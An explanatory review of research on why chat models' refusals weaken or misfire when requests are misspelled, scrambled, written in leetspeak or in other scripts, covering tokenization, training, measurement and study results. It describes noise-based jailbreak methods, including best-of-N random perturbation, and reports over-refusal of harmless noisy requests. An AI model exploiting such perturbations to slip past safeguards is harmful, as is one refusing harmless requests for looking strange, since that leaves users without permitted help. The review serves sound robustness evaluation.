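# Why Refusal Fails on Noisy Input That Language Models Still Understand

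## What happens between a garbled request and a refusal?

Chat models are language models trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions. The same training teaches them to refuse some requests, either by declining on safety grounds or by warning or redirecting the user instead of answering. A model that refuses a harmful request in clean text often stops refusing when the same request is misspelled, scrambled or written in another script, even though it can still work out what the request means when asked.

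The puzzle is easiest to see on a harmless question:

- Clean: How long should I boil potatoes for salad?
- Misspelled: How long shoud I boil potatos for sald?
- Scrambled: How lnog sohuld I biol ptatoeos for saald?
- Respelled with digits: H0w l0ng sh0uld 1 b01l p0t4t03s f0r s4l4d?

A reader can understand all four, though the last two take a little longer, and so can a capable chat model. A model that understands a garbled question about potatoes might still fail to refuse a garbled request for something dangerous, even though we would expect it to understand and refuse that request. Following a request through the model helps show where refusal could fail.

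### From letters to a reply

Before most language models process a request, a program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list. A common word often has its own token, but the tokenizer usually has to build a misspelling from fragments. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, gives the example of the multilingual model mBERT, whose tokenizer keeps "doctor" whole but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) point out in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that a single-letter edit forces the tokenizer to split the surrounding word again, which disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping the word.

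The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; every layer reads from it and adds a result back. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer ℓ is

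$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

The first addition comes from attention, the part of a layer that moves information from one token's position to another's. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

Garbled text requires extra processing by attention. Suppose the tokenizer splits "ptatoeos" into four fragments. None of them relates to vegetables on its own, so attention in some layer has to combine their vectors before later layers can use the fact that the question is about potatoes. A model might do this only in its late layers, or only when the prompt points to the spelling. Refusal depends on the same vectors. In many open models, it follows a single direction in the residual stream, called the refusal direction, closely enough that removing that direction suppresses refusal.

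Before a request reaches the model, a chat template wraps it in special markers that show who is speaking. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training after pretraining, illustrates this with a system instruction to talk like a pirate and a user who asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Markers open and close both the instruction and the question, and a last marker opens the assistant's turn for the model to complete. Noise in a request changes only the user's words and leaves the markers intact, so even a badly scrambled request still has the form of something an assistant should reply to.

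At that last position the model produces its first word. It converts the final vector into a probability for every token on its list:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

Here LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the program then always picks the most probable token. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) and *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) both use this method for their main measurements of refusal under noise. Because the same input always gives the same reply, any difference between the replies to clean and noisy text must come from the noise rather than chance. But greedy decoding also hides how close the choice between tokens was. If the token that begins a refusal is only slightly more probable than the next one, a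 small change in the probabilities is enough to reverse their order, and the recorded behaviour changes completely.

The model adds each new token to its input before producing the next, so the opening of a reply strongly influences the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusals tend to begin with a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". Once a reply begins this way, a refusal is the natural continuation in ordinary language.

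### Where a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these stages unusually fully, because its developers released the data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. In pretraining, the model first learned to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then some training on long documents. The result is a base model, which is built to continue text and little else. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?"

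Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning first trains it to imitate good replies to sample requests. This stage typically scores only the tokens of the reply, so it trains the model to answer requests, not to predict what users type. Preference training then uses pairs of replies to shift the model towards the reply in each pair chosen by people or another model. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for generating replies that score well. In the newest form, the score comes from a program that can check the answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Some models also learn to write a thinking trace before the visible answer, and Olmo 3 has versions with and without one.

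Refusal comes mainly from post-training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the usual objective for supervised fine-tuning as a weighted sum of two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i l(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j l(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

The left-hand sum pairs harmful requests $x_h$ with refusals $y_r$, and the right-hand sum pairs benign requests $x_b$ with ordinary answers $y_a$. The penalty $l$ grows as the model gives the desired reply a lower probability. A larger α makes the model safer but somewhat less helpful. Preference training can also encourage refusals, by favouring them over harmful answers. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that most safety training still happens after pretraining, but that researchers have begun to put safety data into the earlier stages too.

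Nothing in the training objective concerns spelling. The model learns to refuse the harmful requests in its training set and any others it processes as similar, which may or may not include a garbled request. Pretraining also uses far more data than post-training. It covers trillions of tokens, which presumably include many typos, slang terms and home-made romanizations. Lambert estimates that excellent post-training uses around a million prompts, and only some of those concern safety.

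### Kinds of input noise

Input noise is any change to how a request is written that leaves its meaning recoverable. Its kinds can be roughly ordered by what they disturb.

| What changes | Harmless example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | "potatoes" enters as "pot" and "atoes" instead of "potato" and "es" | Every character |
| Spelling | "potatos", "ptatoeos", "p0t4t03s" | The language and, for the most part, the script |
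| Script | The Arabic greeting "مرحبا" becomes "mar7aba" | The language and the wording |

Retokenization changes the tokens that encode a text without changing its characters. Users can't do it by typing, because it requires direct control over the model's input, but it is useful to researchers because it isolates the change in tokens that every other kind of noise also causes. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) therefore treats it separately from typos, which it uses as a baseline.

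Most accidental noise is spelling noise. *TokSuite* lists slips to a neighbouring key, letters that scanning software misreads, missing characters, missing spaces and swapped letters. Vega and colleagues also distinguish changes to characters scattered through a request from the insertion of a single run of extra characters, which leaves most of the words whole. Look-alike characters are a borderline case between spelling noise and a change of script. A Cyrillic "а" in an English word looks right to a person, but the tokenizer processes it as a different character.

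Systematic changes, or rewritings, need more care, because a model can fail on them for uninteresting reasons. Bin Safi chose three with this in mind. Arabizi, the everyday way of writing Arabic in Latin letters and digits, has no single standard, so a model can learn it only from examples, and poor results might only mean that it saw too few. ITRANS avoids this problem for Hindi. It maps Devanagari, the script of Hindi, onto plain keyboard characters by fixed rules, so the conversion can be derived from the script itself. Leetspeak, which writes some letters as digits, as in the last potato question, stays in English, so weak Arabic or Hindi cannot explain a model's failure on it.

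Changing the script also changes the spelling, and changing the spelling nearly always changes the tokens. A drop in refusal under Arabizi or typos could therefore reflect problems at several levels at once, and only retokenization tests the effect of the tokens alone.

### A missing refusal is not yet an answer

Many studies report only the share of requests that the model refused in each condition. Under noise, that share can be misleading because a model has more than two ways to reply. Bin Safi sorts replies into four groups. A refusal declines, warns or redirects for safety reasons. An on-topic answer addresses the request, such as by giving a boiling time for the potatoes, even a wrong one. An off-topic reply is fluent text about something else, as when a model takes "ptatoeos" for a Greek place name and recommends the beaches. The last group is unusable text, which is empty, garbled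 or repetitive.

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in clean text but only 40 of the same requests in noisy text. The 50 replies that are no longer refusals may all be harmful answers, in which case the noise has defeated the safety training, or they may all be off-topic, in which case the model has produced nothing harmful. The refusal rate is the same either way. Counting compliance instead of refusal doesn't settle the matter. Vega and colleagues use a yes-or-no judgment of whether the reply complies with the original request, so an off-topic reply counts as a failure to comply. A refusal-only measure counts that reply as a failure to refuse. Two studies of the same model can therefore disagree only because they use different measures.

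Refusals are also ambiguous evidence of comprehension. Bin Safi calls a reply engaged if it either answers or refuses the request, because a model that refuses has presumably understood the request. But a model might also refuse strange text because it looks suspicious, regardless of its meaning. Counting refusals as proof of understanding also makes it partly circular to ask whether models refuse what they understand. Measuring comprehension properly requires a test in which the model has no chance to refuse. A simpler way to detect indiscriminate refusal is the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched harmless ones. A model that refuses everything garbled has a high refusal rate but a harm gap near zero.

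An on-topic reply to a harmful request isn't always harmful, since it may be general or purely cautionary. Bin Safi's judge sorts replies into the four groups without regard to harm, and a separate judge then checks the on-topic ones for specific, usable content.

These judges are language models working from written instructions. The older method searches a reply for stock phrases. According to *CompOrca* (2026), most work still relies on a list of thirteen refusal openings from 2023, which transfers poorly to other collections of text. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) explains that such rules miss soft refusals, partial help, and answers that begin with a safety warning. A model acting as judge can handle these if its instructions cover them. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a disclaimer followed by the requested content counts as compliance, while a reply on the harmful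 subject without the usable specifics counts as refusal. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) labels refusal and unsafe compliance separately, so one reply can receive both labels. Its judge also sees the original English request, a sensible precaution when the version the model received is hard to read.

The reliability of the labels depends on the judge. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human annotators checked 500 replies that a small model had labelled as refusals and found an answer in 27% of them. Larger judges seem to do better, but they are also less reliable on noisy requests. Bin Safi had two strong models from different companies label the same replies as engaged or not. They agreed on 99% of replies to plain English requests but 80% of replies to Leetspeak, and on 95% for Arabic but 77% for Arabizi. A gap of a few percentage points between two noisy conditions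 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

### Three explanations and what they owe

Mismatched generalization is the hypothesis that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle, so the model may be able to handle a noisy request without having learned to refuse it. Its defenders need to show that when noise stops a model from refusing a request, the model answers it, and that safety training on noisy requests restores refusal.

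According to the shallow alignment hypothesis, safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so a small disturbance there can prevent the refusal altogether. If this is right, noise should make the usual refusal openings less likely even when the model has detected that the request is harmful, and models that have also learned to refuse partway through a reply should refuse noisy harmful requests more reliably.

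According to the tokenization account, noise breaks familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, which the model no longer connects with the harm it learned to refuse. If so, splitting unaltered text into different tokens should lower refusal rates by itself, and noise that breaks words into more pieces should lower them further.

These explanations can all be true together. A fragmented word that never appeared in safety training might weaken the model's internal signal of harm just enough to change a close decision at the first token. But neither narrow safety data nor a fragile opening obviously explains off-topic replies, because if a model understood a request and merely failed to refuse it, we would expect it to answer.

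## How much do refusal rates change when the input is noisy?

Published results conflict on whether noise raises or lowers refusal rates. In November 2024, Vega and colleagues reported that light random noise led open chat models to comply with more harmful requests. Two studies from autumn 2026 found that heavier changes often made similar models comply less, or refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Vega and colleagues gave each noisy request 25 chances to succeed, one of the later studies added a notice that the text was encoded, and few researchers have sent harmless requests in the same form for comparison.

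### Twenty-five noisy copies of each request

Vega and colleagues tested 17 open models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on SORRY-Bench, a public set of 450 requests spread evenly over 45 classes of harm. Some classes are mild, such as requests for medical or legal advice, so an answer isn't always dangerous. They made 25 copies of each request with random noise and had a judge model label one greedy reply to each copy.

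The comparison covered six types of noise. Three replace, add or delete characters at scattered positions. Deletion, for example, can produce "How log should I boil potaoes for salad?" The other three insert a random string at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. With the string at the end, the question might read "How long should I boil potatoes for salad? x7#Qv".

Among the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, those from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families had explicit safety training. They complied with 14% to 47% of clean requests, and the most effective type of noise for each model raised compliance by 11.6 to 21.6 percentage points. Mistral, Vicuna and Zephyr had no explicit safety training but still refused some requests, and noise raised their compliance by similar amounts.

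Scattered changes generally raised compliance much more than insertions did. In Llama 3 8B they added 12.1 points on average, against 1.8 for insertions, and in Phi 3 Small they added 20.2 against 6.8. The difference was much smaller in Mistral 7B (20.4 against 17.6). Altering more characters tended to raise compliance further, while lengthening an inserted string had little effect. Vega and colleagues suspect, but didn't test directly, that scattered changes break up more of the request's tokens, which can produce a text that keeps its meaning but looks unlike anything in the safety data.

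Larger models were usually safer under noise, but safety did not increase steadily with size. Averaged over all six types of noise, Qwen 2 complied with 71% of requests at 0.5 billion parameters, 48% at 1.5 billion and 61% at 7 billion. Part of this pattern was already present in clean text, where the same models complied with 48%, 34% and 47%. Noise therefore added 23 points in the smallest model and about 14 in each of the other two. In Phi 3, noise raised compliance more in the largest version (19 points) than in the middle one (14 points).

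Compressing Llama 3 8B's weights to four bits, a common way to run a model on modest hardware, raised its compliance by only 1.1 points on clean requests but by 10.5 points on noisy ones. A system instruction urging the model to be safe cut its compliance with clean requests from 23.6% to 9.1%. With that instruction in place, scattered noise still raised compliance by 8.7 points.

### What repeated tries do to the figure

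Since greedy decoding never varies its reply to the same text, the clean requests in this comparison had one chance to get through, and the noisy ones had 25. If each try has a chance $p$ of avoiding refusal, the probability of at least one non-refusal in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose each noisy version of a request has an independent 2% chance of getting past refusal. A study that tries 25 versions of each request and counts any success would report a success rate of about 40% ($1-0.98^{25}$), but a person who sent only one version would succeed 2% of the time.

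The result also depends on how the chance of getting through varies between requests. Suppose half the requests never get through and the other half have a 4% chance per try. The average is still 2%, but now about 64% of the vulnerable half get through at least once, or 32% of all requests. Without knowing this variation, nobody can calculate the chance on a single try from the reported figure.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in Llama 2 chat models by varying the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable token. Over most of the range, the average chance of a harmful reply on one try stayed near 20%, but the share of requests with at least one harmful reply in 49 tries kept rising. This happened because more requests went from almost no chance of a harmful reply to a small chance, which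 was often enough to produce at least one in 49 tries.

For most types of noise, Vega and colleagues counted a success only when a minimum share of the 25 replies complied. They required two replies when they added or deleted characters, and three when they replaced characters or inserted a string at a random point. One reply was enough for strings at the start or end. In the example where every request has a 2% chance, requiring two compliant replies reduces the result from 40% to 9%, and requiring three reduces it to about 1%. When only half the requests are vulnerable, requiring two gives 13%, so the uneven case now has a higher rate than the even one.

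They chose these minimums to control errors by the judge, which can matter as much as the repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues express the problem as

$$E(\text{measured rate}) = \text{TPR}\,\alpha + \text{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of true successes that the judge counts, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Noise can change the error rates even when it leaves α alone. After checking 1,220 sets of replies by hand, Vega and colleagues estimated that the any-success rule wrongly counted 2.4% of failures on clean requests but 19.7% on requests with replaced characters.

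Suppose one request in five truly drew a compliant reply in both conditions. With their error estimates in the formula, the any-success rule would give about 20% for clean text and 36% for noisy text, a 16-point difference caused entirely by judging errors. Requiring three compliant replies lowers the noisy figure to 22%. The gains of 11.6 to 21.6 points already include this correction, so judging errors probably don't explain most of them. But the gains still measure how many requests occasionally get through under noise, which is very different from how often a noisy request gets through.

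Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that the share of requests that get at least one harmful reply rises steadily as the model receives more randomly altered copies of each request. This held even for closed frontier models of 2024.

### How much of the gain comes from the noise itself?

A fair baseline gives the clean request as many tries as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 unaltered requests, sampling 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B at a high temperature. A judge counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of the requests. The strongest of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, with a different judge. Many of the requests weren't really harmful, which inflates both figures, but the attack probably didn't do much better than repeating the clean request.

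Vega and colleagues ran a similar check by sampling the models' replies, so that a clean request also got 25 chances. The table shows the results for scattered noise at a temperature of 0.7, which is in the range people commonly use. Gains are in percentage points.

| Model | Clean compliance, one greedy reply | Clean compliance, 25 sampled replies | Gain from noise, greedy | Gain from noise, sampled | Gain from noise, sampled, any success counts |
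|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 23.6% | +13.6 | +5.6 | +15.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 38.7% | +12.1 | +2.5 | +12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 23.6% | +7.0 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 33.3% | +20.2 | +5.8 | +19.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 71.6% | +19.1 | −3.4 | +6.4 |

Sampling alone raised compliance with clean requests by 9 to 25 points. Against that higher baseline, noise added little compliance in three of the models and seemed to make the other two slightly safer. This comparison holds noisy requests to a stricter standard, though, because they needed two or three compliant replies to count as successes and clean requests needed only one. The last column counts one compliant reply as a success in both conditions. All five gains are then positive, but the figures again include the judge's extra errors on noisy requests.

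The true effect of noise probably lies between the values in the last two columns. It looks small for Llama 3.1 and larger for Llama 2 and Phi 3. Much of the result under greedy decoding seems to come from borderline refusals, which almost any random change to the input or the choice of tokens would sometimes have reversed.

### When a model refuses harmless requests too

All these figures come from harmful requests, so they don't show whether a model detects harm through the noise or refuses anything strange. To test this, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They generated one response to each request with greedy decoding. In the noisy versions, they replaced many Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes and put the result in a short template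 stating that the text was encoded. They repeated the test with Unicode's styled mathematical letters in place of the Cyrillic ones.

Each cell below gives the refusal rate on harmful requests, minus the rate on harmless ones, and the resulting harm gap.

| Form of the request | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Tülu 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82 | 0.92 − 0.11 = 0.81 | 0.95 − 0.16 = 0.79 | 0.38 − 0.01 = 0.37 |
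| Look-alike letters | 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.00 | 0.91 − 0.30 = 0.61 | 0.93 − 0.48 = 0.45 | 0.91 − 0.63 = 0.28 |
| Styled letters | 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18 | 0.86 − 0.09 = 0.77 | 0.44 − 0.06 = 0.38 | Model can't read them |

With look-alike letters, all four models refused between 91% and 99% of harmful requests. Llama also refused 99% of harmless requests, so its refusals no longer depended on harm. Qwen refused 30% of harmless requests and kept most of the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. A test that used only harmful requests would miss this difference and make the four models look about equally safe. It would also make Mistral look much safer with noisy input than with clean text.

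The styled letters instead lowered the same models' refusal of harmful requests, from 92% in clean text to 59% for Llama and from 95% to 44% for Tülu. Noise can therefore raise or lower refusal rates even in a single model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, depending on which characters replace the originals.

Zhang and colleagues told their judge to count a reply as a refusal even if it merely repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. When two other language models checked a sample, they put an estimated 49% and 63% of the refusals into those categories, so many of the refusals on noisy input were not made on safety grounds. For look-alike letters, leaving out the replies that repeated the request barely changed the harm gap, so the contrast between harmful and harmless requests doesn't depend on those replies.

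A difference in comprehension doesn't explain the contrast either. When asked to restate the look-alike text, three of the models did about equally well on harmful and harmless requests. Tülu restated 88% of the harmful requests and 78% of the harmless ones, a difference too small to explain its gap.

A lower refusal rate on styled letters does not mean that the models gave harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues did not report harmful compliance because their judge for it wrongly flagged 61% to 70% of replies to harmless clean requests.

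With only 100 requests in each group, small differences may be due to chance. The fall in the harm gap under look-alike letters is statistically clear for Llama, Qwen and Tülu but not for Mistral. The high refusal rates also leave little room for differences between models on harmful requests. The range of characters is narrow too, because only these two of the seven character changes that Zhang and colleagues tried gave usable results on more than one model. The rest were mostly unreadable or drew too many replies that just repeated the request.

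### Is it the characters or the wrapper?

The noisy requests differed from the clean ones in two ways, because they had altered characters and also came with an announcement about encoding. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues put the unaltered requests into the same template. Writing Δ for the harm gap, the total loss then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{noisy}} = (\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{template}}) + (\Delta_{\text{template}}-\Delta_{\text{noisy}})$$

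The left-hand bracket is what the template costs by itself, and the right-hand one is what the characters add to it.

The template caused most of the drop in Llama's harm gap. The model refused 10% of harmless requests in clean text and 83% of the same requests when a notice about encoding preceded them, even though every letter was normal. Its harm gap fell by 0.84 in this run, with 0.67 of the drop coming from the template and 0.17 from the characters. In Tülu, the template accounted for 0.28 of a 0.37 drop.

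The template accounted for 0.02 of Qwen's loss, and the characters accounted for 0.25. In Mistral, the template alone seemed to widen the gap slightly and the characters then narrowed it, though the template's effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

Llama's harm gap therefore fell to zero mainly because the model was told that the text was encoded. Such announcements may resemble attempts to get round a safeguard. The drop is much weaker evidence of how the model would treat a request full of odd letters that came without an announcement. Vega and colleagues did not announce their noise, so both studies can be right about Llama 3.1 8B. The model complied slightly more often under their lighter noise, when given 25 tries, and refused nearly everything when told that the text was encoded.

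Researchers have rarely measured over-refusal of noisy text. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform a request, and only one, by Handa and colleagues in 2025, reported how often models wrongly flagged harmless requests transformed the same way. The rate reached 40% in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model.

Vega and colleagues found a related problem in a version of Zephyr 7B that had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns to refuse attacks by training on examples of them. These attacks ended in nonsense strings, and the model seems to have learned to refuse the strings themselves. When a harmless question ended in 25 random characters, the model complied about 45% of the time, compared with 85% for the original Zephyr.

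### One try on heavier noise

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) avoided the problem of repeated tries by sending each request once. The study tested five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests, each written in clean text and in six altered forms. The judge distinguished harmful answers from safe responses, which decline, warn or redirect, and from replies that misread the request.

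Harmful answers became less common with every alteration to the text. Across all five models, they fell from 22.9% in clean text to 16.9% with look-alike letters and 2.4% with Leetspeak. But safe responses also fell with Leetspeak, from 76.9% to 60.4%. Both rates fell because the models misread more than a third of the Leetspeak requests and mostly replied to something else. A study that recorded only refusals would have reported a 16-point loss of safety, while one that recorded only harmful answers would have reported a 20-point gain.

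The averages mostly reflect one model. Mistral 7B gave 85% of all the harmful answers in the study. It answered 91% of the harmful requests in clean text, so noise could not lower its refusal rate much. Look-alike letters reduced that 91% to 59%. In the other four models, the same letters changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 2.5 percentage points in either direction.

Llama 3.1 8B, which also appears in the other two studies, gave harmful answers 0.7% of the time in clean text and 2.3% with look-alike letters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate in clean text was far below the 14% that Vega and colleagues found, which may be partly because the requests in SORRY-Bench are milder.

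The text around a request also mattered here. In one altered form, which kept the original spelling but put the request inside a question with emojis, Gemma 2 9B's rate of harmful answers fell from 12% to 0.3%, while Mistral's rose from 91% to 99%. Most of the other altered forms also contained emojis or extra wording, and Maddula had no control like the template test to separate the effect of these additions from that of the changed characters. Maddula also tested no harmless requests, so we can't tell from the study whether the models refused because the requests were harmful or because they looked strange.

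The models used four-bit weights, which may have made misreadings more common. The judge also seems to have labeled too many replies as misreadings. A person checked 29 of these labels on the most heavily altered forms and found that six of the replies were safe responses and two were harmful answers.

### Frontier models

The best direct evidence on a frontier model dates from November 2024, when Vega and colleagues ran their test on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. GPT-4o complied with 34.9% of the clean SORRY-Bench requests. Noise raised that rate by 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points, depending on the type of noise, which was a smaller increase than in most of the open models. The test again used 25 copies and greedy decoding, and it included no harmless requests for comparison.

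No published measurement from 2026 appears to show how noise changes a current frontier model's refusal rate, let alone its harm gap. The summary of single-turn tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless replies to harmful requests and little over-refusal of benign ones, but gives no separate result for noisy text. OpenAI's *path to astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks are attempts to get past a model's safeguards by any means, so a total across many kinds doesn't show the effect of noise.

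The effect would also be harder to measure in a deployed model, because providers often run separate classifiers that block harmful requests or replies. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates classifier blocks from the model's own refusals for Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. A classifier blocked 17.4% of them, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Noise might reduce only the classifier's blocks or only the model's refusals, and an outside user who counted only whether an answer came back couldn't tell which.

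A refusal rate on harmful requests would be hard to interpret alone, because frontier models differ in how often they refuse harmless requests even when the text is clean. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the prompts in the benign group and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, though that group had only 12 prompts, with five trials of each. The wording around a prompt can also change the refusal rate. Across the full set, one alternative framing raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusals from 0.6% to 86.7%. A noise test on such models would therefore need harmless requests and a control for the surrounding wording.

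Noise still affects what these models can do. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), random keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on ordinary reasoning questions by about 9 points, and by about 15 points when it used extended reasoning before answering. Accuracy scores don't show whether its refusals suffer in the same way.

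## Do models understand the requests they stop refusing?

The gap between understanding and refusal exists only if models understand the noisy requests they stop refusing. Small open models often don't, at least while they are replying. Bin Safi found that several of them could usually identify the meaning of a rewritten request when asked to, but mostly wrote about something else when given the same request as an ordinary prompt.

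### Scrambled and misspelled text in harmless tasks

By 2023, the best language models could read text that most people would struggle with. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) took sentences from recent news, scrambled all the letters in every word and asked models to restore the originals. Scrambled this way, the potato question might read "oHw olng dhlsou I olib ettposoa rfo aldas?" GPT-4 reduced the edit distance between the scrambled sentences and the originals, which is the number of single-character changes that separate two texts, by more than 95%.

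A model might do badly at this unusual exercise and still be able to read the text, so they also asked multiple-choice questions about scrambled passages. Because a model can answer some questions without the passage, they measured accuracy again with random letters in place of the real ones. They then calculated how much of the passage's benefit survived the scrambling:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{A_{\text{scrambled}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

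GPT-4 kept 87.8%. Other models came fairly close when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but fell far behind when every letter could move. On math word problems, full scrambling lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 67% to 64%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 53% to 30%.

Ordinary typos can also do more damage to a long task than to a short one. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on simulated keyboard slips. One typo for every ten words barely affected how well the Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Seven typos for every ten words cut their accuracy on multi-step school mathematics from about 40% to 27%. Heavy noise hurt the sentence task too, with Gemma 3 4B scoring 56% under the lightest noise and 43% under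 the heaviest. Guessing would score about 33%. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not make the models more robust to typos.

Models sometimes give wrong answers to noisy problems that they can read. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, mixed meaningless characters into grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen3 30B's accuracy fell from 94% to 43% when it answered without a thinking trace. Only 22% of its replies included a correct clean version of the problem, and about a third included no clean version at all. Telling the model to remove the noise raised accuracy to 66%, and a single worked example raised it to 79%. The problems and the noise were the same each time, so the model could decode many problems that it had not decoded correctly on its own. Llama 3.1 70B wrote out a clean version in only 5% of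 its replies until it was told to.

### Three meanings of "understands"

These results suggest that "the model understands the request" can mean at least three different things.

- **Decoding on request:** the model can identify or restore the meaning when a prompt asks it to.
- **Decoding while replying:** the model works out the meaning in the course of an ordinary reply, with nothing in the prompt to draw attention to the spelling.
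- **Recognising harm:** the model represents the decoded request as harmful.

A model can decode noisy text on request but fail to decode it while replying, and it can decode a request while replying but fail to recognise that it is harmful. For example, it might restore a garbled question about potatoes perfectly when asked to correct the spelling, yet mistake the same text for a place name when asked to answer it. It might also read a veiled threat correctly and miss that it is a threat. To refuse a request because of its content, a model must both decode it while replying and recognise the harm. Most demonstrations that models can read noisy text only test decoding on request.

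### What replaces the missing refusals?

Bin Safi sent 200 harmful requests to ten open chat models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each request came in six forms: Arabic and Arabizi, Hindi in Devanagari and in ITRANS, and English in normal spelling and in Leetspeak. Each model replied once to each form, using greedy decoding, for 12,000 replies in all. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused, first in the normal form and then in the rewritten one.

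| Model | Arabic → Arabizi | Hindi → ITRANS | English → Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 93 → 56 | 96 → 59 | 98 → 46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92 → 4 | 96 → 6 | 99 → 40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78 → 12 | 86 → 18 | 98 → 88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97 → 24 | 99 → 26 | 98 → 32 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94 → 5 | 84 → 14 | 98 → 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97 → 12 | 90 → 24 | 99 → 28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 94 → 14 | 90 → 24 | 98 → 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91 → 12 | 90 → 9 | 95 → 46 |
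| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 42 | 98 → 52 | 98 → 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97 → 74 | 98 → 86 | 97 → 78 |

Every model refused less often after every rewriting, and most of the drops were very large. The full set of outcomes, averaged over the ten models, looks quite different from the collapse of safety training that these figures alone would suggest.

| Kind of reply | Arabic → Arabizi | Hindi → ITRANS | English → Leetspeak |
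|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 93.2% → 25.4% | 92.5% → 31.8% | 98.0% → 47.8% |
| On-topic answer | 5.6% → 5.0% | 5.8% → 8.7% | 2.0% → 0.4% |
| Off-topic reply | 1.2% → 64.2% | 1.4% → 57.5% | 0.1% → 51.8% |
| Unusable text | 0.1% → 5.5% | 0.2% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Off-topic replies replaced most of the refusals. On-topic answers were slightly less common in Arabizi and Leetspeak than in normal Arabic and English, and only somewhat more common in ITRANS than in Devanagari. The judge's labels seem reliable enough for differences this large. Speakers of the three languages checked samples and agreed with the judge in 88% to 96% of cases on whether a reply engaged with the request.

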